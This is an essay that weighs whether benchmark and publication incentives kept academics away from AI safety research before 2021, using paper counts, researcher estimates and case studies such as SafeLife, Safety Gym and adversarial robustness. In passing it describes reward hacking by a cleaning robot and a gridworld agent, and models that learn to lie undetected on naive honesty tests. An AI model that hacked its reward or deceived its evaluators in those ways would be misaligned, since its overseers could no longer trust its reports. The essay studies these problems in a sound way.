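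Work without a benchmark also grew while benchmarks dominated. Mathematical theories of learning flourished in the 1990s, as Koch and Peterson describe, and researchers judged them partly by whether a method was simple or needed little data. Interpretability, a more recent example, has no generally accepted metric, yet 31% of respondents in Michael and colleagues' survey had worked on interpretability and analysis in the previous three years. Only 26% had worked on machine translation and multilingual systems, although translation has had standard automatic metrics for decades. The survey doesn't measure growth, but work on interpreting neural networks can't have been common among language researchers before about 2013, because few of them used such networks then.

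Research on building explainable models was popular, but researchers disagreed about its direction. Half of the respondents who took a side thought that most recent work was on the wrong track, and without an accepted test, neither half could easily prove the other wrong.

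## How few academics worked on AI safety before 2021, and who blames the incentives?

Whether academics neglected AI safety before 2021 depends on how broadly safety research is defined. Under a broad definition, researchers had published many thousands of papers, a large share of them from universities. Under a narrow one, a rough estimate is that 40 academics worked on it full-time.

### How many papers there were

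In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside reported that about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 were related to safety. The conference had a few thousand papers, so 2% is several dozen. Hendrycks counted them by hand, and the two published neither a list of the papers nor their criteria. Both thought safety should make up more than 30% of machine learning research, so they had some reason to see the number as low. Their definition of safety research seems fairly broad, since it includes robustness, the detection of unusual inputs, honesty and the avoidance of power-seeking.

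A later count with a stricter definition gave a much smaller share. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR by title and abstract. The model labeled 31 of the 4,674 papers from 2021 (0.7%) as AI safety, and 9 of the 2,701 from 2019. The count put fairness, reliability and explanation in separate categories, which probably explains much of the difference from Hendrycks's figure.

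Both counts cover only leading conferences. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched much more widely. They used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by how they cite each other, built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They looked for AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers used terms such as "adversarial example", "interpretability" or "reward learning". They found 42, read titles from each and kept 13. They then read a random sample of abstracts from those 13 and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

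Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. About 6,200 were in clusters on robustness, 5,000 on interpretability and 4,000 on reward learning, in which a system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. All AI clusters together held more than 1.9 million papers, so safety made up less than 1%. The method misses safety papers in other clusters and includes some papers whose authors may not have had safety in mind. Toner and Acharya suspected that much of the work on reward learning was really about making robots more responsive to their users.

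They also found a cluster on AI risk and the future of AI, which is closer to the narrow sense. They judged about 41% of its 1,268 papers relevant, or roughly 520. Its most cited work was *The Singularity is Near*, a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Next was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tried to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems for researchers.

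The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also at Georgetown, used a broader definition of AI safety and got larger numbers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which uses the same data, reports a higher share for American authors, at 5% of the 172,621 AI papers they published between 2017 and 2021.

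ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts any research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on biased data, explainable models and testing before release. CSET staff labelled sample articles by this definition, and ETO trained a program to imitate their judgments. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the program sometimes labels unrelated articles as safety research. It also found that safety research still made up about 2% of AI research after another year of growth.

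ETO's figures are a poor guide to the balance between benchmarked and unmeasured problems. Under its rules of thumb, an article is less likely to count as safety research if it relies on benchmark gains to show its value, or if it mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for future work. Research agendas usually don't count. The figures therefore probably leave out some benchmark-driven work and much of the early conceptual work on keeping advanced AI under control.

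### How many people there were

Most estimates of how many people worked on safety use the narrow sense of the term. Vox reported that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. Benjamin Todd, who has written about careers in AI safety, put the number at about 30 in 2017.

The most detailed estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who listed safety organisations and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The total for technical research in 2022 was about 300. For earlier years, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nobody in its founding year to its size in 2022. On that assumption, the figures imply about 107 people in 2020:

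| Where they worked in 2020 | Estimated people |
|---|---|
| University groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge | 39 |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 43 |
| Elsewhere, including independent researchers and some students | 25 |

These numbers are rough. The method would underestimate the 2020 staff of an organisation that hired mostly early and overestimate the staff of one that hired late. The total is also twice Vox's, though the field was tiny by either estimate. The 39 academics would be about one in 4,000 of the people who posted computer science preprints in 2021.

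The updated list in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) includes 16 technical organisations that existed by the end of 2020, nine of which were university groups or individual professors. Universities had a little over a third of the people in McAleese's figures for 2020. This fits Transformer's description of safety research as increasingly the work of companies and non-profits, but academics still had a real presence, even in the narrow sense.

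McAleese probably also missed some academics. A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that the method counts people at safety organisations, whereas many academics do safety research without calling it that. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends part of the week on new alignment methods but would not be counted.

Counts of researchers at companies are no more reliable. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated in *State of AI Report 2022* that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's report. McAleese found the same number in the whole technical field in 2022. Companies did hire more safety researchers, but a threefold rise in one year probably also reflects a change in who was counted as one.

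The table below brings the main figures together.

| Period | Papers or people | Idea of safety | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | Articles with English titles or abstracts | Very broad | About 30,000, or 2% of AI research | ETO |
| 2017–2021 | AI papers by American authors | Very broad | 5% of 172,621 | Semafor |
| Up to 2021 | Papers in eight clusters | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | 15,197, or less than 1% of AI research | Toner and Acharya |
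| 2021 | Papers at NeurIPS | Fairly broad | About 2% | Hendrycks's hand count |
| 2021 | Papers at three conferences | Narrower | 31 of 4,674, or 0.7% | Language model's count |
| Up to 2021 | Papers in one cluster | AI risk and the future of AI | About 520 | Toner and Acharya |
| 2020 | Full-time technical researchers | Narrow | About 50 | Vox |
| 2020 | Full-time technical researchers | Narrow | About 107, with 39 at universities | Calculation from McAleese's 2022 figures |

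### The dispute over definitions

Some researchers think the narrow sense gives a misleading picture of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh surveyed peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from before November 2023. They report in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press) that the number of papers had risen steadily since 2016 and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction. Most dealt with engineering problems and cybersecurity. They argue that equating AI safety with preventing extinction shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could turn anyone who doubts the extinction arguments against safety measures in general.

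Their review supports the claim that academics had produced a large literature on safety in the broad sense. So does ETO's *AI safety*, which lists the largest producers of safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Seven of the top ten are universities and two are companies.

The review is weaker evidence that little work was done in the narrow sense, because much of that work never went through peer review. Many researchers posted it on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reports that David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. Some said they already worked with everybody they wanted to reach, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. A search of conferences and journals would miss most of what these people wrote, but it should find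 most of what academics wrote, since academics need such publications for their careers.

The incentive explanation is therefore relevant only to safety problems that few academics worked on, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Many academics were already working on other safety problems, such as robustness to hostile inputs.

### The argument that incentives are to blame

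Hendrycks and Woodside made the case in a series of posts in 2022, when Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. Hendrycks had already created several widely used benchmarks, so he knew the subject well and had a stake in it. The posts mostly give advice on how to draw more machine learning researchers into safety, and that advice implies an explanation of why so few had come.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks wrote with Woodside's help, opens with "Metrics drive the ML field." It argues that anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield must define metrics for it, and that turning those metrics into benchmarks is crucial to getting researchers' attention. In the posts, Hendrycks and Woodside add that the main obstacle to changing the field's attitude to safety was a lack of interesting, ready-made tasks and of money to pay people to do them.

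Isabella Duan, writing about AI governance, made a similar argument. According to Duan, benchmarks are very common in most of machine learning but rare in AI safety. Once researchers accept a benchmark, reviewers start to expect results on it and funders take notice, so a good safety benchmark would give researchers a professional reason to work on safety. Duan thought this might be especially useful in China, because competing on benchmark scores is technical work that doesn't require researchers to take a political position.

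Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Machine learning researchers mostly choose problems on which they can show progress with an accepted metric.
2. Reviewers and employers reward that kind of progress.
3. Before about 2021, most safety problems in the narrow sense had no accepted metric.
4. Creating a metric was difficult and might bring its creator no reward, so few people tried.
5. Some academics would have worked on these problems if the incentives had been different.

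If all five are true, the incentives kept some academics away. The argument doesn't say how many.

The interviews and surveys of language researchers give the first two premises some support, but Hendrycks and Woodside themselves describe an important exception. They think researchers often care more about whether a problem is interesting than whether it is useful, especially in areas without concrete metrics. There, they say, people can publish work of little practical use because reviewers find it interesting. They also think conference awards favour theory. If they are right, an academic with an elegant idea about an unmeasured safety problem had a way to get published, and the lack of a metric was less of a barrier than the argument suggests.

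The third premise is plausible for problems such as supervision, but neither Duan nor Hendrycks and Woodside counted how many safety problems had a metric.

The fourth has better support, because a successful benchmark is hard to make. The Center for AI Safety recommends a test that has at least a few thousand examples, so that researchers can detect a 1% improvement, and that produces a single number as the result. Current systems should score badly, to leave room for improvement, but the creators should also show that a new method can raise the score. Scoring should not require human judgment. This last recommendation is almost impossible to follow in a study of how well people supervise AI systems, because the people are part of what the study measures.

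A serious fault in any one respect can leave a benchmark without influence. The Center for AI Safety mentions ease of use, cost, connection to a real problem, tractability, resistance to cheating and room for new methods. If a new benchmark had an independent 80% chance of being good enough in each of these six respects, its chance of being good enough in all of them would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Even a good benchmark may fail because researchers prefer the one everybody else uses.

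Duan calls work on a new benchmark a "high-risk investment with uncertain gains", particularly for junior researchers. Duan's rough guess is that a modern benchmark needs 1,000 examples, which would take two or three people less than a year and only about $30,000, too little to include normal salaries. That may be too few examples, because when scores are around 50%, chance moves them by about 1.6 percentage points, enough to hide a 1% improvement. Persuading others to use the benchmark also requires a good reputation and contacts in the subfield, which few doctoral students have.

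The fifth premise is the hardest to check because it is about what people would have done. Incentives can only deter someone who is otherwise interested. Suppose about 40 academics worked on narrow safety problems in 2020. That number is consistent with 400 having been interested and the incentives deterring 90% of them, or with 50 having been interested and the incentives deterring 20%. Better incentives could have added 360 academics in the first case but only 10 in the second.

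The proponents' own writings suggest that few academics were interested. Duan says that a benchmark can't by itself convince people that a problem matters, and that it helps most when many researchers already think the problem is important but have only anecdotes to discuss. According to Duan, SafeLife, a safety benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error, received few submissions. Duan also gives a simpler reason for the shortage of safety benchmarks: there were few safety-conscious researchers to build them.

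Hendrycks and Woodside also list eight causes of neglect besides incentives, including short-term thinking at companies, researchers' optimism about technology, their lack of relevant training, and the subject's low respectability. Hendrycks took the last of these into account in 2021 when he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. The paper left out a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster) because much of the academic audience would not have been receptive.

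### Was it too early for a metric?

The main objection to the argument is that some safety problems had no metric because nobody understood them well enough to design one. In that case, academics may have stayed away because they couldn't see how to make progress, and would have done so even if reviewers hadn't cared about benchmarks.

Honesty is a good example. A model is dishonest if it says something it believes to be false, so a test of honesty has to establish what the model believes. Duan points out that it isn't clear what it means for a model to believe or know something. A researcher could count false statements instead, but a model that repeats a common myth may be mistaken rather than dishonest. The count would fall as the model learned more facts, even if it became no more honest.

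A premature metric can also do harm. Duan warns that a naive honesty test penalises only the lies it can detect, so the models with the best scores will include both honest models and skilled liars. If researchers then compete to raise the score, they may produce better liars and report this as progress on safety. People could then trust a system that deceives them, which is a more serious harm than the effort wasted on a poor image benchmark.

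Critics of Hendrycks and Woodside's posts similarly complained that the approach reduces safety to a search for good metrics. They argued that people also need theory to notice dangers that no existing benchmark covers. Woodside replied that theory had contributed little to deep learning's progress and so was unlikely to do better for safety, but conceded that a usable theory would give much stronger guarantees than trial and error.

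Hendrycks and Woodside also argue that researchers don't need to understand a whole problem before measuring part of it. Engineers who want a faster racing bicycle can start with a wind tunnel, which is much simpler than a road but similar enough to learn from. Similarly, nobody had to define vision before using ImageNet, and methods that did well on it turned out to be useful for many other tasks. It is hard to know in advance whether a simplified problem resembles the real one. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that some simplified problems leave out too much, such as the small, artificial grid worlds in which some researchers test learning programs. The Center for AI Safety says that turning a vague idea into a metric is the most difficult part of designing a benchmark.

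Some metrics also weren't possible until models improved. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from language models, includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, so it couldn't have been built in that form before GPT-3 existed.

Incentives may still have mattered at an earlier stage. Before anyone can measure honesty, somebody has to work out what honesty means for a machine, and a paper that only clarifies a concept has no results table for a hurried reviewer to check. If reviewers discouraged such papers, they slowed the conceptual work needed to design a metric. The objection therefore weakens the incentive explanation most where researchers were free to do that work and still couldn't find a good metric, and least where a reasonable metric was possible for years but nobody had a career reason to build it.

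### What the explanation predicts

If incentives were a major reason so few academics worked on AI safety, safety problems with an accepted metric should have attracted many more of them than equally important problems without one. Academics should also have started working on a problem soon after it got a good benchmark, even if funding, the available models and opinions about AI risk had not changed. If disbelief in the risk was the main obstacle, a new benchmark should have drawn few people until opinions changed. If the lack of capable models was the main obstacle, academics should have started working on safety when they got access to such models, whether or not a benchmark existed.

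If publication incentives explain why few academics worked on AI safety, researchers who depended less on conference papers, such as professors with permanent posts and staff at non-profits, should have been more willing to take up problems without benchmarks. Stuart Russell, who was already an established professor when he founded his centre at Berkeley, fits the pattern. But such people also tend to have more money and more freedom to hold unpopular views, so their choices don't show that publication incentives were the cause.

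More direct evidence would come from asking academics why they didn't work on safety before 2021. If publication incentives kept them away, many should remember worrying that they couldn't publish the work. If most say they never took the problem seriously or never thought about it, changing how reviewers judge papers would have brought few of them into the field.

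## Did safety problems with a metric draw more academics than those without?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) offers a rough test of whether problems with a metric attracted more academics than similar problems without one. The paper described five safety problems in the same practical terms, but some were much easier to measure than others. The easily measured problems got more academic attention over the next few years. However, they had also been getting more attention beforehand, and the clearest exceptions suggest that a metric was neither necessary nor sufficient to attract academics.

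### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote for other machine learning researchers. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns points for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
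- Scalable oversight: people can check the robot's work only occasionally, so it has to learn from cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals, which would do damage in an office.

*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post that announced the list, described most earlier discussion of AI safety as "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without superintelligence, and presented all five problems as practical faults in ordinary systems. If talk of superintelligence put academics off, this presentation should have helped all five about equally.

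The five problems had already received different amounts of study, though. Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier work on distributional shift and safe exploration, and called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five. They found less on scalable oversight, side effects and reward hacking, and most of the work on reward hacking was theoretical.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested a first experiment for each problem. To study side effects, a program would have to move a block past vases that stood in different places every time. For scalable oversight, a program would see its score on only 10% of its attempts, but researchers would judge it on all of them. For safe exploration, they wanted a suite of environments that could serve as a benchmark. An academic who wanted to build a test could have started from any of these suggestions.

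### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. In the best-known early example, from 2014, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus in ways no person would notice, and a neural network confidently classified it as an ostrich. Adversarial robustness, the ability to resist such attacks, is not strictly one of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues mentioned it under the neighbouring subject of security and as one form of reward hacking. But it is the best case for the incentive explanation, because almost everything about it suited the way machine learning researchers judge papers.

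The standard task uses CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker may raise or lower every number by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. The metric is robust accuracy:

(1/n) Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], where the minimum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Here xᵢ is a photograph with its values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, yᵢ is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and 1[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A photograph therefore counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under the worst change the rules allow. If a model recognises 95 of 100 unaltered photographs and an attacker can make it misclassify 40 of those 95, its robust accuracy is 55%.

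Adversarial robustness can be reported as a single percentage on free data, beside the percentages from earlier papers. The usual defence is to attack each batch of training images and train the model on the altered versions. If the attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long as normal. A small CIFAR-10 classifier that would take half an hour to train on a rented A100 takes five and a half hours and costs about $10. Larger networks take longer, but a student with one GPU can compete.

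The metric can make a defence look stronger than it is when the attack used to test it is weak. Nobody can check every permitted change, since there are up to 17 options for each of 3,072 numbers. Researchers instead use programs that search for a harmful change. If the search succeeds, the model is certainly vulnerable on that photograph, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed.

In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, a post about later work, Carlini recalls how he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner studied the defences that appeared at ICLR 2018. The vast majority did not improve robustness. They only made adversarial examples harder for the standard searches to find, and slightly modified searches still found them. Reviewers at this leading conference had accepted the papers, apparently because the results tables looked good. This fits the incentive explanation well,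 since it suggests that a paper on this subject could be published on the strength of a number that was wrong.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the problem with *RobustBench*, a leaderboard that tests every model in the same way. It uses AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. An earlier large study using AutoAttack had found nearly all the defences it tested to be weaker than their creators had reported. The leaderboard soon covered more than 120 models.

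The subject was already crowded by August 2019, when Carlini, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted over 1,000 papers and said that more than one new paper appeared every day. Toner and Acharya found 4,406 papers in the largest of their robustness clusters, and judged about 96% of a sample relevant. The robustness clusters as a whole contained almost nothing from before 2014, and grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017. Carlini also kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda group has continued the list with a program trained to recognise such papers, and added 2,806 in the following year, or about eight a day.

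Few of these papers would count as AI safety under a strict definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to count safety papers from three leading conferences. It found only 105 from 2020 to 2022, and adversarial robustness was the largest area. The model must have classified most work on adversarial examples as something other than safety. Many of the academics who worked on this problem were probably interested in security or in how neural networks behave, and may not have thought of themselves as working on AI safety.

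### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a part of the distributional shift problem that is also easy to measure. A researcher trains a classifier on the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then mixes the test photographs with pictures of other things, such as house numbers. The model scores each picture on how unfamiliar it seems. The usual metric is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a set of such tests and a simple baseline method in October 2016, four months after the list of five problems. The experiments are even easier to run than those on adversarial examples, because the researcher doesn't need to search for attacks and can often use a model someone else has trained.

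Academics took up the subject. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described it as actively studied under several names. The number of papers is hard to estimate. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search because so many areas of machine learning use the term, which suggests that the wider problem was far from neglected.

The wider problem was also much older than these tests. Economists have spent decades on methods that still work when a model is partly wrong, and Amodei and colleagues cite papers on the subject from 1949. They wanted a machine learning system to usually perform well on unfamiliar data and to detect when it was performing badly. The new tests measured part of the second requirement. Even there, progress was limited. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues reported in 2021 that detectors for large photographs still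 couldn't reliably identify random noise as unfamiliar.

### Safe exploration before and after Safety Gym

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and some of its errors could be dangerous. In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common way to measure how well a program avoids them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe 18 simulated environments in which a robot earns reward for its task and separately runs up a cost for unsafe behaviour. The aim is to find the behaviour π that

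maximises J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost and d is the highest cost the designer will accept. Suppose d is 25. A robot that earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 60 breaks the limit, so a robot that earns 15 at a cost of 22 is the better one.

Ray and colleagues recommended reporting three numbers: the trained robot's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. They included the last one because a robot that becomes careful only after many accidents hasn't explored safely. They also ran several existing methods as baselines for others, including Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam had published with colleagues in 2017. To their surprise, it did badly compared with methods that simply adjust a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training.

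By 2022 the benchmark was one of the most popular in its area, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), and other researchers had built variants with more robots or a different physics simulator. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor that a team at Peking University released the following year. Researchers have continued to build new tests, including *GUARD* (2023) and *CRAX* (2026).

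Research on safe exploration predates Safety Gym, so the benchmark is weaker evidence for the incentive explanation than it first appears. Ray and colleagues, who built it, cite work on the subject from 2008 and 2012 and surveys from 2014 and 2015, and the mathematics of rewards with cost limits goes back to a 1999 book. They built Safety Gym because researchers in the field all used different tests, which made their methods hard to compare. The benchmark may then have attracted more people, but reinforcement learning was growing anyway, and none of these sources separates the two effects.

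Safety Gym also tests a version of the problem in which the designer has already specified what is dangerous. Critics objected that this only moves the difficulty, since a designer who can get the reward wrong can also get the costs wrong. Ray and colleagues replied that programs could learn the costs from human feedback, and that a rule against hitting people would be useful whatever the robot's task. Still, much of the work that followed Safety Gym concerned known hazards rather than the unforeseen behaviour that worries people who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense.

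### Tests for side effects that few academics used

Side effects are harder to define than adversarial examples. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised for every difference between the room now and the room at the start would resist all change, including changes that other people make. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still is better, but suddenly standing still can do harm if the robot is carrying something heavy. The penalty also depends on how the room is measured, since a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or never changing.

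Researchers at DeepMind nevertheless built a test within 18 months. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) wrote in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that most technical work on safety had until then been theoretical. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced their team's nine small grid worlds, which illustrate side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration and several other problems. The program receives an ordinary reward, while the researcher also records a hidden performance score that takes safety into account.

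In the world for side effects, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for a recent version. Pushing the box straight down is quickest and earns a visible reward of 45, but the hidden score is only 35 because the program cannot undo the move. Taking a detour to push the box sideways earns 43 on both measures. A program that maximizes only the visible reward will therefore choose the harmful route for two extra points. Leike, Martic and colleagues tried two of the leading learning programs of the time, and neither solved the set satisfactorily.

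SafeLife followed in December 2019 from the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profits. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases the test on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A program moves through the grid and earns points for its task, and the test records how much it disturbs everything else. Because the grid keeps changing by itself, SafeLife averages its state over many steps after the program has finished, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains.

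In theory, SafeLife had most of what a good benchmark needs. A computer scored the results and could generate endless new levels of adjustable difficulty. The first programs that Wainwright and Eckersley trained performed their tasks well but did a lot of damage, which left plenty of room for improvement. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page explained how to submit a result.

Some academics used SafeLife. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner et al. applied an earlier method to it that had worked only in toy worlds. Under this method, a program loses points whenever an action changes its ability to achieve some other randomly generated goal. For example, a program that destroys a pattern can no longer use it for anything else, so it learns to leave the pattern alone. The paper was ready in June 2020, six months after SafeLife's release, and NeurIPS accepted it that year.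 *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning* followed in October 2020. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran a range of programs in SafeLife for a workshop in February 2021.

That is three papers in about 14 months. There may have been others, but probably not many, since Isabella Duan reported that SafeLife received few submissions. At the rate Carlini gave in 2019, more than 400 papers on adversarial examples would have appeared in the same time. Even if the true number for SafeLife was ten times as high, there would have been more than 13 times as many papers on adversarial examples.

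A defender of the incentive explanation could say that SafeLife had only a year to become known, which is a short time for a new benchmark. The gridworlds had three years before 2021, but they were so small that many researchers may not have taken results on them seriously. The 2022 survey of reinforcement learning describes them as a testing ground for simple methods that store a separate value for every situation, and most researchers had moved on to neural networks. These explanations are reasonable, but they imply that a metric isn't enough and that researchers also have to believe the test resembles a problem worth solving.

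More researchers have recently started using the gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests language-model agents on five of them, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses them for a similar purpose. The worlds were already available, but by 2026 researchers had agents that could read a description of a world and plan a route through it. More capable models seem to have made an old metric more interesting, which fits the rival explanation that safety researchers had to wait for suitable systems.

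### Scalable oversight and reward hacking

The result for reward hacking was similar to that for side effects. The gridworlds included tests for it. In one, a program is supposed to water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head so that every plant looks watered. Toner and Acharya searched for "wireheading" and "specification gaming", two names for forms of reward hacking, but neither search led them to a cluster devoted to the subject.

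Scalable oversight seems to have had no widely used test by 2020. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a program sees its score in only a tenth of its attempts, which would have taken little compute to run on simple video games. But the researcher can always look up the game's true score afterwards, so the experiment measures how well a program copes with scarce supervision and leaves out the harder case in which the supervisor can't tell good work from bad. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 164 papers on scalable oversight at the three conferences from 2019 to 2026. Very few can date from before 2021, because it counts only 35 safety papers on all subjects for 2019 and 2020.

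Reward learning, a related subject, was much larger. The three most cited works in Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and the number of papers grew fairly steadily through the 2010s. Robotics researchers could measure success by showing a robot how to do a task and checking whether it could then do it. Few seem to have been thinking about supervising a system more capable than themselves.

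### Interpretability grew without an agreed metric

Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters contain more papers than their main cluster on adversarial examples. Work on interpretability grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, at about the same time as work on robustness, although interpretability still had no accepted metric. At the leading conferences, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest area of safety research in 2023, and by 2026 the language model had counted 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness.

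One reason may be that interpretability papers could impress reviewers in other ways. The most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's clusters, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in 2014, showed pictures of what different parts of an image classifier respond to. Readers can see at once that such pictures are interesting. Zeiler and Fergus also used them to find faults in Krizhevsky's network and build one that scored better on ImageNet, so their paper included a record benchmark result even though interpretability had no metric of its own. Other researchers could use a benchmark in the same way, but this would have been much harder for someone working on the supervision of systems that did not yet exist.

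Law may also have played a part. The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and lawyers have since debated whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Toner and Acharya suggest that this may have encouraged European interpretability research. The EU came a close second to the United States in that area, while China was far behind but strong in robustness. If the pattern reflects the law, demand from outside the field can account for some of the research that the incentive explanation attributes to metrics.

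### Comparing the cases

The table sets the five problems beside adversarial examples and interpretability. The paper counts come from Toner and Acharya and run up to 2021.

| Problem | Work before mid-2016 | Tests available by 2020 | Papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Little | Gridworlds (2017), SafeLife (2019) | Not searched for |
| Reward hacking | Little, mostly theory | Gridworlds (2017) | No cluster |
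| Scalable oversight | Some | None widely used | No cluster, but about 4,000 on reward learning |
| Safe exploration | A lot | One gridworld (2017), Safety Gym (2019) | No cluster |
| Distributional shift | A lot | Out-of-distribution detection (2016) | Term too common to search for |
| Adversarial examples | Growing since 2014 | Accuracy under small pixel changes, RobustBench (2020) | 4,406 in the main cluster |
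| Interpretability | Growing | None generally accepted | About 5,000 |

The missing counts seriously limit the comparison. A problem can lack a cluster even if researchers worked on it. Toner and Acharya also found no cluster when they searched for "safe exploration", which has a long literature. Papers on reinforcement learning may have ended up in large general clusters. The comparison of the five problems therefore relies mostly on what researchers wrote about how active each area was.

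On that evidence, academics worked most on safe exploration and distributional shift, which also had the most widely used tests. But five problems are too few to rule out coincidence. There are ten ways to choose two problems from five, so if two have a popular test and two are heavily studied, the pairs would match by chance one time in ten. The result is weaker still if the gridworlds count as metrics for side effects and reward hacking, because four of the five problems then have a metric, and both heavily studied problems would be among them by chance six times in ten.

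If a test becomes a benchmark only once a community adopts it, then every benchmarked problem has a community by definition. The incentive explanation depends on the stronger claim that offering a good test attracts researchers who would not otherwise have worked on the problem. SafeLife is the clearest trial of that claim here, and it attracted few researchers.

Earlier interest predicts the outcome just as well as the tests do. The two problems with a large literature in 2016 were the two most active in 2020, and Safety Gym can't explain research that began a decade before it. For adversarial examples, a metric came before the growth in papers and a shared leaderboard came after it. Researchers could report from the start how often their changes fooled a network. The 8/255 limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images became common after Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT used it in 2017, around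 the time the number of papers took off. The leaderboard followed three years later, after more than 1,000 papers. The simple metric may have helped to attract researchers, who then built the benchmark.

The measured problems had other advantages. Work on adversarial examples used the same photographs and networks as ordinary image classification, so anyone in that part of the field, the largest, could start at once. Companies had reason to care, because a few stickers can make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The failures were also easy to understand, such as a computer classifying a school bus as an ostrich.

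Side effects and reward hacking mattered less to companies in 2016. Amodei and colleagues observed that a system that only makes recommendations has limited power to cause harm, and that a program may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They suggested that this could explain why the two problems had received so little study. Reward hacking was also awkwardly associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others concerned with superintelligence, who had been writing about it for years.

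We can separate these advantages from the metric in only two of the cases. Interpretability was close to existing work, useful to companies and easy to explain, and it grew without an accepted metric. Side effects had a metric but fewer of the other advantages, and attracted few people. Both cases suggest that the other advantages mattered more than the metric, but they can't establish it, particularly since SafeLife was so new and interpretability researchers could use scores from ImageNet.

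### What a metric changes within a problem

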